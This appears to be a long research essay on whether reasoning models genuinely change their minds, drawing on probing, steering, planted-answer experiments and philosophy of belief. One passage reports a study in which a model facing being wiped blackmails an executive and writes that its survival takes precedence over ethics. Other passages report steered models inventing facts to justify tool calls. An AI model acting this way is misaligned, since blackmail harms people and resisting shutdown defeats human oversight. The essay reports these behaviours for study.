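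A model can also switch answers without writing any reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason only in their activations. It counts a switch when one answer leads for at least three consecutive steps, and another later leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. One version of the model switched in 32% of cases. In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. A learned habit of writing "wait" could not explain these switches, though these models work quite differently from those that write out a trace.

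### When the text turns to another option

The most direct way to look for staging is to read the activations just before the model names something other than its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained one probe to identify the option the model would mention next and another to identify the final answer, and applied both at the same points.

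On an artificial reasoning task, researchers probed the activations of Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate, when the final answer had not yet appeared in the text. The probe for the next candidate mentioned was right 96.6% of the time, but the probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, hardly better than the 18.6% expected from guessing. The model went on to answer correctly in all of these cases, but there was no clear sign that it had already settled on that answer when it named the wrong candidate.

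The results were very different for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on MMLU. Han and colleagues looked at points where the next option mentioned within 64 tokens was not the final answer. The probe could read the final answer much more easily than the upcoming mention. In traces where they could compare the two stages, the probe identified the final answer 73.1% of the time before the text mentioned it and 90.0% afterwards. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5%.

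This is roughly what a staged revision would look like internally, with the text mentioning B while the activations indicate C. But a model that favours C may still write "Option B says" in order to rule B out. Many of the mentions could come from an orderly review of the options, and in that case the model never claimed in the trace that the answer was B.

The two experiments also differ in the model, the task, the probe and the points examined, and the researchers could not determine which of these reversed the result. They tried a more closely matched comparison, but some of the probes did not train properly.

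### How many revisions could be staged

A model can stage a revision only in a trace that states at least two answers. By Cheng and colleagues' rule, only 11% to 16% of traces did. Even if the models staged all of those revisions, a final answer that was settled early in any other trace would only mean that the model kept the answer it stated. Counting hedged guesses as answers would add more traces with rival answers, but a model that writes "maybe" hasn't clearly claimed to hold that answer.

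Traces with two distinct answers contained 11 to 17 proposals on average, depending on the model, roughly twice as many as traces with one distinct answer. That many proposals would be surprising if the model had its final answer all along, though a longer trace is also more likely to include a stray answer.

*First Try Matters* found that models reflected more after their first answer on easy problems than on hard ones. This fits the idea that much of the checking concerns answers the model reached early and kept.

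The steadily confident traces collected by Boppana and colleagues are the best place to look for staged revisions. If one of them stated a different answer before switching to the final one, the probe would have favoured the final answer the whole time. R1 backtracked in about one in 1,000 steps of its steadily confident traces. If each trace had 50 steps, that would be one backtrack per 20 traces, and some of those would correct a step in the working rather than an answer. Some replaced answers may also have been counted as realisations or reconsiderations. The researchers don't report how many of the 215 traces stated an answer other than the final one.

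A proper count would start with traces that replace one stated answer with another. A researcher would cut each trace just before the first answer, so that the model could not copy it, and compare the forced answer and the probe's reading with the answers the trace goes on to state. In a trace that states 12 and later changes it to 15, the revision was probably staged if both methods gave 15 at the cut. If both gave 12, the model probably changed its mind.

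None of these studies reports such a count. The Python trace is a fairly clear change of mind, and the "New World Order" trace is a clear case of keeping an answer. The trace in which Qwen 3.5 9B endorsed C while its activations favoured B is the closest to a staged revision, but Li and colleagues don't say whether the model later replaced C with B.

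## Whether an answer that can be predicted has already been decided

Suppose a probe reads 15 from the handshake model's activations before the model has written a word. A sceptic might conclude that the model had already decided on 15, and that everything in the trace, including the 12 and the recount, was for show. This conclusion depends on a chain of four steps:

1. A probe can predict the final answer from early activations.
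2. So the model already represents that answer.
3. So the model is committed to it.
4. So the later reasoning is idle, meaning that it makes no difference to the answer.

Only step 1 is something researchers observe. The other three are inferences, and each can fail even when the one before it holds.

### What a probe might be reading

You could correctly predict that a friend will accept a job offer whether or not she has decided. You might know only that the job pays twice her present salary, which is a fact about the offer, and she may not have opened the letter yet. You might know that she likes the sound of the job but hasn't thought it through, so she has a leaning. You might know that she plans to ask her brother, who is persuasive and thinks she should take it. You would then be making a forecast about the effect of that conversation, and it could be right even if she is now inclined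 to refuse. Or she may already have decided to accept.

A probe can succeed for any of these reasons, because it is trained to use whatever in the activations helps predict the answer.

| What the probe reads | Would the model give this answer if stopped now? | Could later reasoning change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of the question | Not necessarily | Yes |
| A leaning | Probably | Yes, fairly easily |
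| A forecast | Not necessarily | Yes, if the reasoning takes an unexpected turn |
| A decision | Yes | Only with difficulty |

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates the present answer from the forecast with two probabilities. One, $\pi_t$, is the probability that the model would be right if someone made it answer at step $t$. The other, $\Phi_t$, is the probability that its final answer will be right. The two are equal at the last step, $\tau$, because the current answer is then the final one. It follows that

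$$\Phi_t - \pi_t = \mathbb{E}[\pi_\tau - \pi_t \mid \mathcal{F}_t]$$

where $\mathcal{F}_t$ is everything the model has written so far. The gap between the two probabilities is the improvement we should expect from letting the model continue. Just after "The answer is 12", the handshake model might have a 10% chance of being right if stopped, but an 80% chance of ending on the right answer because it usually recounts. On a multiple-choice version of the question, a good probe could therefore predict 15 at a point where the model itself would still say 12.

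In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's written reasoning would end in a wrong answer. After the first step of reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the text. AUC is the chance that a random trace with a wrong answer gets a higher error score than a random trace with a right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Steering against the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and strong steering lowered it by 6 points in one model. The researchers compare the signal to a thermometer because it can detect errors but not correct them.

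They also say that models know about their errors and conceal them, which goes further than the evidence. The probe may partly be detecting how hard the problem is. In several ordinary models, wrong attempts scored higher than right attempts at the same problem, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation there. In the one reasoning model they tested, a distilled version of R1, they found no such difference, though they had only 14 problems to compare. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a probe can predict whether a model will succeed before the model writes anything, and that the predictions get worse as GPT-OSS reasons for longer. We would expect this if more of the outcome then depends on the reasoning.

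A successful prediction also doesn't mean that the model has planned its trace. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that activations generally contain little information about the reasoning more than a couple of tokens ahead, except in tasks where the text follows a regular pattern.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) may show a model leaning towards an answer before it has decided. Jo told Qwen3-8B that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away, and the model had to choose between walking and driving. The car has to be there, but the model chose walking in at least 85% of runs under every system prompt. Jo then used another tool to read the activations before the model stated its answer. In five of the six runs that ended in "drive", the tool's reading had pointed to "walk". The model may have leaned towards walking in those runs and later changed course. But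 a tool biased towards "walk" would give the same result, and this tool's performance depended on how the question was worded. It passed 11 of 16 checks when asked whether the model would say walk or drive, but only 2 of 16 when asked what the answer would be.

### Answers readable before any reasoning

The best-known evidence for early decisions comes from Cox and colleagues, who studied five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models were instruction-tuned, meaning that developers had trained them to follow requests but not to reason at length. They wrote short explanations because the prompt asked for them. They had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a statement fitted clues about the order of some objects. The probe read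 the activations at the last token before the explanation.

The researchers also took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced each explanation with either an ellipsis or reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer. The table shows the range across the five models.

| Task | AUC of the probe | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by opposing reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
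| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most. For instance, reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6% on that task, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. The easiest answers to predict were mostly ones the models could reach without writing anything.

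In one of the anachronism questions, a man at the battle of Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone. A probe that detected the clash of dates would predict the model's answer well without detecting any decision. But the actual probe can't have been detecting only the correct answer, because Qwen 2.5 1.5B got 67.2% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning, and the probe predicted its answers, including the mistakes, with an AUC of 0.988. The probe must have been tracking something about how this model responds to the question, which may have been a misleading feature of the wording.

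Step 2 therefore has fairly good support on the easier tasks. However, Cox and colleagues think the probe detects general concepts, such as "impossible", that point to an answer in the context of a particular question, and probably not anything like "my answer is A". A leaning might consist only of an active concept of that kind.

### When the text follows the push

When Cox and colleagues steered the models along the probe's direction, the answer often flipped, more often than with random directions. The written reasoning sometimes changed to match. One model had correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi, but when steered towards "yes" it wrote that he was a basketball player. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

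Many of the flipped responses look more like confusion than rationalisation of a decision already made. The researchers had a language model reclassify 200 of them. Its original labels put 54% in a category where the text contained a false premise and the conclusion didn't follow either. Only 23.5% invented premises that supported the answer, and 20% drew an unsupported conclusion from true premises. However, the confused responses became more common as the push got stronger.

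The Messi case is also ambiguous. If the direction represents plausibility, the push may have led the model to write a false premise, which may then have led it to the wrong answer. In that case, the push affected the answer through the written reasoning. The limes case is harder to explain this way, because the answer changed while the premises stayed true. But the researchers kept pushing at every token, including the answer itself, so they may have influenced only the choice of the last word. They acknowledge this and leave open whether they had changed an earlier commitment.

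Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe was considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, where its AUC was still above 0.9, and steering flipped hardly any more answers than random directions did. They suggest that reasoning models work out their answers mostly in the trace. The weaker probe supports this, but the failure to flip answers may have a technical cause. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends different tokens through different parts of the network. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left GPT-OSS out of their steering experiments because they thought mixture-of-experts models needed another technique.

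### Decisions to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues found much stronger early signals in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. A probe predicted the choice before the first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The probe's predictions at the start and end of the trace agreed in over 80% of cases, and the prediction at the end almost always matched what the model did.

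Much of this information may already have been in the prompt. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, a probe that detects the mismatch can predict that the model won't call the tool. One of the benchmarks also combined two existing collections, and the tools fitted the request in only one of them. A probe could do well there partly by recognising which collection a prompt came from.

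Steering again showed that the direction could affect the choice. At the strongest settings, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether it pushed the model towards or away from a tool (the paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%). Steering with an unrelated direction, for true and false statements, flipped none. When Qwen3-4B was asked to play "Baby Shark", it normally replied that it couldn't, but when steered towards calling a tool, it set the volume to 100. On the When2Call benchmark, when steering flipped this model's choice to a tool call, the model usually invented facts or settings to justify the call.

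On When2Call, the same steering towards a tool call flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's choices with reasoning and 29% without, and steering away from one flipped 49% and 18%. Turning off the reasoning should have made little difference if the choice was fixed in advance and the trace only justified it, so the reasoning seems to have partly produced the new choice. In one example, the model reasoned at length about whether "Pleasanton" needed a state after it, then didn't search for a hair salon there. Part of the difference may be because the researchers steered at every token, and reasoning adds hundreds of tokens.

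Other research suggests that the early signal could include a default toward calling a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that the standard prompt text surrounding a request inclines a model to call a tool, and that the content of the request can suppress this inclination. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found that switching reasoning on nearly eliminated unnecessary calls but increased missed ones. Because reasoning often overrides the default, it is at most a leaning.

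### Whether the dip is a decision reopened

About 5% of the way through the trace, the probe's accuracy in the tool experiments fell, and it later recovered. Perhaps the models reopened a question they had closed, as Friedman says a rational person does when double-checking.

The fall might instead occur because the probe reads the activations at only one token, and early in a trace that token may belong to a sentence restating the request. The model's preference could still be present at earlier positions, as it seems to have been when Boppana and colleagues' single-token probes failed. Han and colleagues found that a probe's reading can depend heavily on what the model is about to write. On their artificial task, the probe's accuracy for the final answer was 39% four tokens before the model wrote the answer, 86% one token before, and 39% again two tokens after.

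Making the model choose at the 5% mark would be more informative. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, did something similar, forcing answers from three versions of an Olmo 3 model as they added four- and six-digit numbers. The models could often give the right sum straight after the prompt, but their accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps, stayed low or unstable for much of the working, and recovered near the end. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of the runs in any group had reached a point after which every forced answer was correct.

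This dip is in the answers the models would give, so a faulty probe can't explain it. But it doesn't show that the models gave up an answer. As Dalton points out, a model interrupted in the middle of a column may report a partial result while it still has the information for the full sum. A person who stops halfway through a calculation might do the same.

The cases where the probe's verdicts at the start and end of the trace disagree are more promising, though there may be fewer real reversals than it seems. If a model's chance of calling a tool fell from 0.52 to 0.45, the verdict would change, but there would have been little to reverse. A fall from 0.95 to 0.05 would be a better candidate for a change of mind. The 80% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because the verdicts would agree 51% of the time by chance if each verdict was for a tool call in 57% of cases, roughly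 the share of When2Call questions where a tool call is correct.

Preferences between actions seem to change while models reason. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) forced agents to choose an action at many points in their reasoning. On average, the preferred action switched six times before it settled. In 99.87% of the decisions where the text also stated a choice, the preference settled before that statement, typically by about 520 tokens. So the text can lag behind the decision even when the model decided only after a good deal of reasoning.

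### A decision that appears late

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, got almost the opposite result from the tool experiments. They gave Qwen3-8B part of a conversation between several people and asked it to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a simple classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The probe was still no better than that classifier three-quarters of the way through the trace, but its AUC was 0.976 at the end.

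Unlike the tool experiments, this one checked how much the wording alone could predict. Mendi and Bent also compared cases of the same kind with each other, because they found that mixing conversations from different sources made early decisions look easier to read than they were. These controls may explain some of the difference between the two sets of results. The tasks also differ, because it is often obvious whether a tool fits a request, while deciding whether to interrupt takes more judgement.

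The jump at the end is less informative than it looks. By then the trace may have stated the decision, and the model is about to write it, so the probe could be reading the text or the next word. The same problem affects a comparison with a version of the model that Mendi and Bent trained to decide without reasoning. A probe read that version's decision from the prompt with an AUC of 0.997, but the decision came immediately after the prompt. The low readings during the trace are better evidence, though they come from only 196 cases and a few positions. The main test used short extracts, but in full conversations there was a modest early signal that the wording did not account for.

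Something relevant may also have happened even when the probe's reading is weak. When Mendi and Bent cut the traces in half and made the model decide, 27.7% of its decisions changed. When they replaced the reasoning with filler of the same length, 40.3% changed. The first half of the reasoning was therefore already keeping some decisions from changing, when the probe could still find almost nothing.

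Without reasoning, the model spoke in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, it spoke in 23.2% of them, so the reasoning clearly changed what the model did in most of these cases. It also missed many more chances to speak when it reasoned.

### Three tests of a decision

To get from step 2 to step 3, we need evidence that the early state works like a decision. The state should persist despite contrary reasoning, control what the model does next, and remain when the trace is changed.

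When Cox and colleagues replaced explanations with opposing reasoning, 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed, but only 10% to 38% of those about social acceptability did, although the probe predicted both almost perfectly. We therefore can't infer much about how firmly a model holds an answer from how well a probe predicts it. Dalton reports a similar result for ten sums that the models got right when they answered directly. After reading complete but mistaken working, the least-trained version repeated the wrong answer all ten times, and the most-trained version did so seven times.

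Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues both kept steering the model until it had answered. Their experiments therefore show that steering can change the answer, but not that the model had already decided on one before it reasoned. A better test would change the state once, before the reasoning, and then leave the model alone. If the change lasted through hundreds of tokens and altered the answer, the early state would have had the kind of control we expect of a decision.

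Han and colleagues made a similar brief intervention, but in the middle of the reasoning. Just before a model named one candidate answer, they replaced its activations with those from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap. The researchers treat this experiment as exploratory, and it doesn't establish where the final answer came from.

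Survival is the hardest of the three to interpret, because a model that reaches the same answer after someone edits its trace may have repaired the damage. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that gave correct final answers after reading corrupted reasoning, even when the researchers had removed the question. Those models must have recovered the answer from the damaged text, because they had no question from which to work it out beforehand.

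Repair is less of a problem when edits at different points have different effects. In the traces studied by Scalena and colleagues, changing half of the numbers that came after the jump in the model's confidence left the answer the same in 72% of runs, while changing half of those before the jump did so in only 27%. The answer was much more stable after the jump, as a decision would be, but edits there still changed it in more than a quarter of runs.

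### An early answer that gives way

An answer may have been decided even if it later gives way. Someone who has decided to take a job can still change her mind when she learns the company is about to close. Cox and colleagues describe the early answers in their models as formed before the reasoning but "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasons can defeat them. If that is right, step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because a model can be committed to an answer and still be open to changing it through reasoning.

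The ellipsis results fit this view. Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the original explanations were usually unnecessary. But a different explanation might have changed the answer, just as a bridge that passes a safety inspection might have been closed if the inspector had found a crack.

A sceptic about changes of mind therefore has to show both that an early answer can be predicted and that it is firm enough to withstand whatever reasoning follows. If a model leans towards 12 early on and a recount overturns that leaning, the model has changed its mind.

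## Whether writing the answer down creates the commitment

A model might not favour any answer until it writes one. Suppose the handshake model gives 12 and 15 almost equal probabilities, and the software happens to draw 12. "The answer is 12" then doesn't report a commitment, because the model had none. But every later token depends on text that now includes this sentence, so the model may start to favour 12 because it has written it. In that case, writing the sentence would have created the commitment.

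When an ordinary language model samples one of two possible answers, the text is its only record of which one was sampled. The activations from before the sampling may contain information about both answers.

Even if "The answer is 12" expresses no commitment, writing it may give the model one, which a recount can then overturn. If so, the argument that the model hasn't changed its mind has another gap.

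### Judging that something is so

People also come to believe things by judging them to be true. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman describe judgement as a mental act of affirming something, and belief as a state that this act can produce. A juror who has gone back and forth all afternoon may finally think "He did it" and believe it from then on, in which case her thought created the belief rather than expressing one she already had.

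Judgement doesn't always lead to belief. A nervous flyer can look at the statistics, judge that the plane won't crash, and still believe it will. So if writing an answer is like judging, we still have to look at what the model does next to find out whether it believes the answer.

When 12 and 15 are almost equally probable, which one the model samples is also partly luck, whereas the juror judges by how the evidence seems to her. But people sometimes settle close calls almost arbitrarily and then stand by the result.

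### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a written note can be part of a belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries, and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

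They point to four features of Otto's case, which a reasoning trace shares only in part.

| Otto and his notebook | A model and "The answer is 12" |
|---|---|
| He consults it whenever it is relevant | The model can read the line at every later token, but may give it little weight |
| He can get the information easily | Yes, as long as the line stays in the context |
| He accepts what he finds automatically | Not if it goes straight on to check |
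| He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there for that reason | Doubtful, and false if a researcher inserted the line |

A trace is even easier to consult than a notebook, but the handshake model doesn't accept 12 automatically, since it writes "Wait" in the next sentence. If the model had relied on 12 for a page before questioning it, the case would be closer to Otto's.

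One objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers reply that this needlessly complicates the explanation of his behaviour, since nobody says that Inga first believes only that the address is in her memory.

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something a mind depends on need not be part of that mind. They also argue that marks on paper have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. If they are right, the words "The answer is 12" aren't part of any belief, but reading them could still cause and sustain one in the model's activations. A recount could overturn that belief too, so whether the model changed its mind depends on whether the written answer affects how it treats 12, not on whether Adams and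 Aizawa are right.

### When a model can see its first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether models stick to an answer because they can see it. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was the latitude of a city. The model then received advice, supposedly from another model, and answered again. The researchers had invented both the advice, which agreed, disagreed or was blank, and the other model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. In half of the conditions, they replaced the model's first answer with "xx". Researchers couldn't run the same experiment on people, because people remember what they chose.

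The table shows how often the second answer differed from the first, averaged over all kinds of advice.

| Experiment | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Invented cities, with every latitude given in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Real cities, first answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |
| Real cities, harder questions, OpenAI's o1-preview | 42.6% | 18.1% |

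When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. GPT-4o changed 0.7% of the answers it could see and 35.2% of those it couldn't. Opposing advice changed 39.2% of Gemma's answers when they were visible and 85.0% when they were hidden.

The researchers also measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This increase is hard to justify as a response to evidence. If a model is 0.7 confident in one latitude and the software draws that answer, the draw provides no new information about the city. When the answer was hidden and the advice was blank, Gemma's average confidence was almost exactly the value given by Bayes' theorem.

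Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer substitutes for the evidence that produced it. This often makes sense for people, because a note can preserve the result of reasoning they have forgotten. But Gemma had written only "My answer is b", without any reasoning.

Simple copying doesn't explain the effect. In another experiment, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of the substituted wrong answers and 8.8% of its own correct ones, so its final answer still depended on the question.

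The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the first answer came from another model. The effect therefore requires the model to treat the answer as its own, not just to have it in the text, as we would expect if writing an answer were like making a judgement. However, the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have made its answer seem less reliable.

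These were short answers in a conversation, not lines in a reasoning trace. But if something similar happens in traces, it could help explain why most of them never replace their first answer. Each time a model restates an answer, it also adds another copy to its context.

### Mistakes in the model's own voice

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. He defined a model's "blind spot" as

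$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{mistake in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{mistake in the user's message})}$$

If a model recovered from 80% of the mistakes in user messages but only 28% of those in its own replies, its blind spot would be 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average blind spot for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

This blind spot may be a habit learned from training examples rather than attachment to one's own answers. Tsui found that the examples used to train ordinary chat models contain hardly any self-corrections, while collections of reasoning traces contain many. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The effect also seems smaller for mistakes that models made themselves. When Tsui moved uncorrected mistakes of this kind into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they may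 have been unable to recognise most of the others wherever they appeared.

Position matters for reasoning models too. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three such models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a reason to leave out an obvious choice. When the reason was that Einstein was human and "I hate human", DeepSeek-R1 included the obvious choice 26.4% of the time across 50 such questions, down from 99.7%. The two Qwen models' rates fell to about 8%.

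In a smaller comparison, Hao and colleagues put the same instruction about Abraham Lincoln in either the user's message or the trace. When it was in the user's message, the model wrote that the user wanted to exclude Lincoln, but when it was in the trace, the model wrote "I should avoid Lincoln", as though this was its own decision.

### Reasoning that someone else wrote

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted longer passages in the traces of 7- to 70-billion-parameter models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Some passages were empty rambling. Others solved an unrelated question, a slightly altered version of the question, or the right question incorrectly. In one example, the planted working for a polynomial problem ended with the answer 1/9, when the correct answer was 3/56.

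The researchers first showed the models these passages as someone else's work and asked whether they were helpful. The larger models identified nearly all the irrelevant ones as unhelpful, but all the models were poor at spotting incorrect solutions. The researchers then put the same passages at the start of the models' own traces and let them continue. Accuracy fell for every kind of passage, including the irrelevant ones that the models could easily recognise. In the worst case, it fell by 92% of its original level.

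Adding "But wait, let me think again" after an incorrect solution, or after a complete solution to an altered question, raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points. The models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy. Instructing them to watch for mistakes made almost no difference.

A planted answer of 1/9 may sometimes survive "But wait" because the model has lost track of the question, rather than because it is committed to the answer. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the largest model after short irrelevant passages. In 28 of them, the model simply continued with the unrelated topic. In 29, it expressed second thoughts at least once, but only about details. A model that keeps writing about photosynthesis when the question is about a polynomial seems to have lost track of the question, not to believe that photosynthesis is the answer.

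Models rarely detect changes to their traces. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four large reasoning models that their traces might have been altered, then altered half of the traces. The models' guesses were usually only a little better than chance, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a trace. They were no better at detecting changes to their own traces than to those of other models.

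This isn't surprising, because a model computes the same activations from the same text whether it wrote the words or a researcher inserted them. The label "your answer" made a difference in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues because it was also part of the text.

### What happens when a sentence is taken out

If a written answer shapes what follows, removing it should change the outcome. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested sentences this way by having the model continue many times from a chosen point in a trace. A removed idea can reappear a few lines later, so they kept resampling until it no longer did. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds this takes.

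They used a scenario in which a model reads company emails and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to wipe the model that afternoon. In the traces they studied, the model blackmailed the executive. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly affected the outcome. Sentences that stated a plan, such as threatening to expose the affair, were harder to remove and affected the outcome more.

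The model tended to write the plan again, so the plan seems to have depended on more than the sentence that stated it. But the effect of removing it is hard to interpret, because the researchers measured it only in continuations where the plan never reappeared. A continuation that never mentions blackmail is likely to end differently anyway.

Writing down an answer can have very little effect on the final one. In another experiment, a model decided whether a job applicant should get an interview. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", its final answer was no 99% of the time. But Macar and colleagues found that the sentence itself had a minuscule effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. For example, if "no" was already 98% likely before the sentence, writing it would have raised the likelihood by only one percentage point.

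The handshake trace may be similar. Once the model has written "24 / 2 = 12", it is almost certain to write "The answer is 12". But it may have become committed to 12 much earlier, when the software drew "4" rather than "5" for the number of people each person greets.

A commitment can also build gradually. Macar and colleagues gave a distilled model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 traces that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint, then removed the hint from the question and gave the model opening portions of these traces. Longer portions made the model choose the professor's answer more often, even though it could no longer see the hint. There was usually no sudden jump at any one sentence.

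Early answers can also influence reasoning after the model has begun to question them. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a trace about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first proposed 20, then converted the number another way and got 19. It pointed out the conflict, rechecked its arithmetic, and explained that 20 was wrong because leading zeros don't count. The researchers blocked later positions from attending to individual earlier sentences and measured how the model's predictions changed. The sentence that proposed rechecking 20 strongly affected both the sentence that pointed out the conflict and the one that explained the mistake.

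The number 12 never appears again in the handshake model's trace, but this model treated 20 as a claim it had to reconcile with 19. That looks more like giving up a commitment than replacing one string of words with another, though a careful reasoner might also explain why a mere guess had failed.

### Changing course without writing

The switches in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* show that a model can drop an answer it has never written down. The model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. Its developers varied the number of passes during training, so researchers can see what answer it would give after each pass.

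The researchers gave Huginn 260 four-option questions and 30 passes for each. It usually began by spreading its probability across the options and then came to favour one, but in 32% of cases it later switched to another. Asked how people classify starfish, for example, it first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm", the correct answer. Accuracy was 34% higher when it switched than when it didn't, although only 52% of switches were to the right answer. When none of the options was correct, the model never settled on one.

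A model can therefore have a leaning and revise it without writing it down. Huginn still needs a way to carry the leaning forward, and it does this by passing activations from one round to the next. An ordinary model has to rely more on its text for this.

The experiment doesn't show whether writing the answer down would have made the leaning firmer. To find out, researchers could have such a model write down its leading answer halfway through and then continue. If the model abandoned "fish" less often after writing it than without writing it, writing would have strengthened the leaning.

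### Planted answers and beliefs

If a researcher inserts "The answer is 12" into a trace and the model treats it exactly as it would treat an answer it had generated itself, one might conclude that the model believes neither answer, because a belief should depend on the believer's own assessment, and here the model's assessment seems to make no difference.

But people can have beliefs that someone else planted. In Friedman's example, Inspector Morse really believes his false memories of shooting the doctor. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a belief requires past endorsement, partly because tampering with someone's memory might give them new beliefs. An answer's origin therefore doesn't settle whether the model believes it.

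People with planted beliefs may also explain away evidence against them. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes something similar in models that researchers had altered to misidentify the user's request. In one case, the user wanted a text about blockchain, but the researchers had planted mitochondria as the requested topic. The model inferred that the user probably wanted blockchain, attributed the mismatch to a user error, and wrote about mitochondria anyway.

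Planted answers do weaken the argument that a model must believe 12 because it sticks to it. If models stick to almost any text in their traces, including text about the wrong question, then sticking to 12 is poor evidence of an attitude to 12 in particular. How the model uses a planted 12 would be better evidence. If it believes 12, it should calculate that the handshakes take two minutes at ten seconds each, and it should give up 12 when it works out that each person has five others to greet. The model that corrected most of the planted wrong answers about even numbers shows that a model can assess an answer even when it appears to be its own.

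If a planted 12 passed both tests, the researcher would have given the model something very like a belief, and the recount would revise it, even though the model had never worked out the answer. Morse would change his mind in the same way if he discovered his memories were false.
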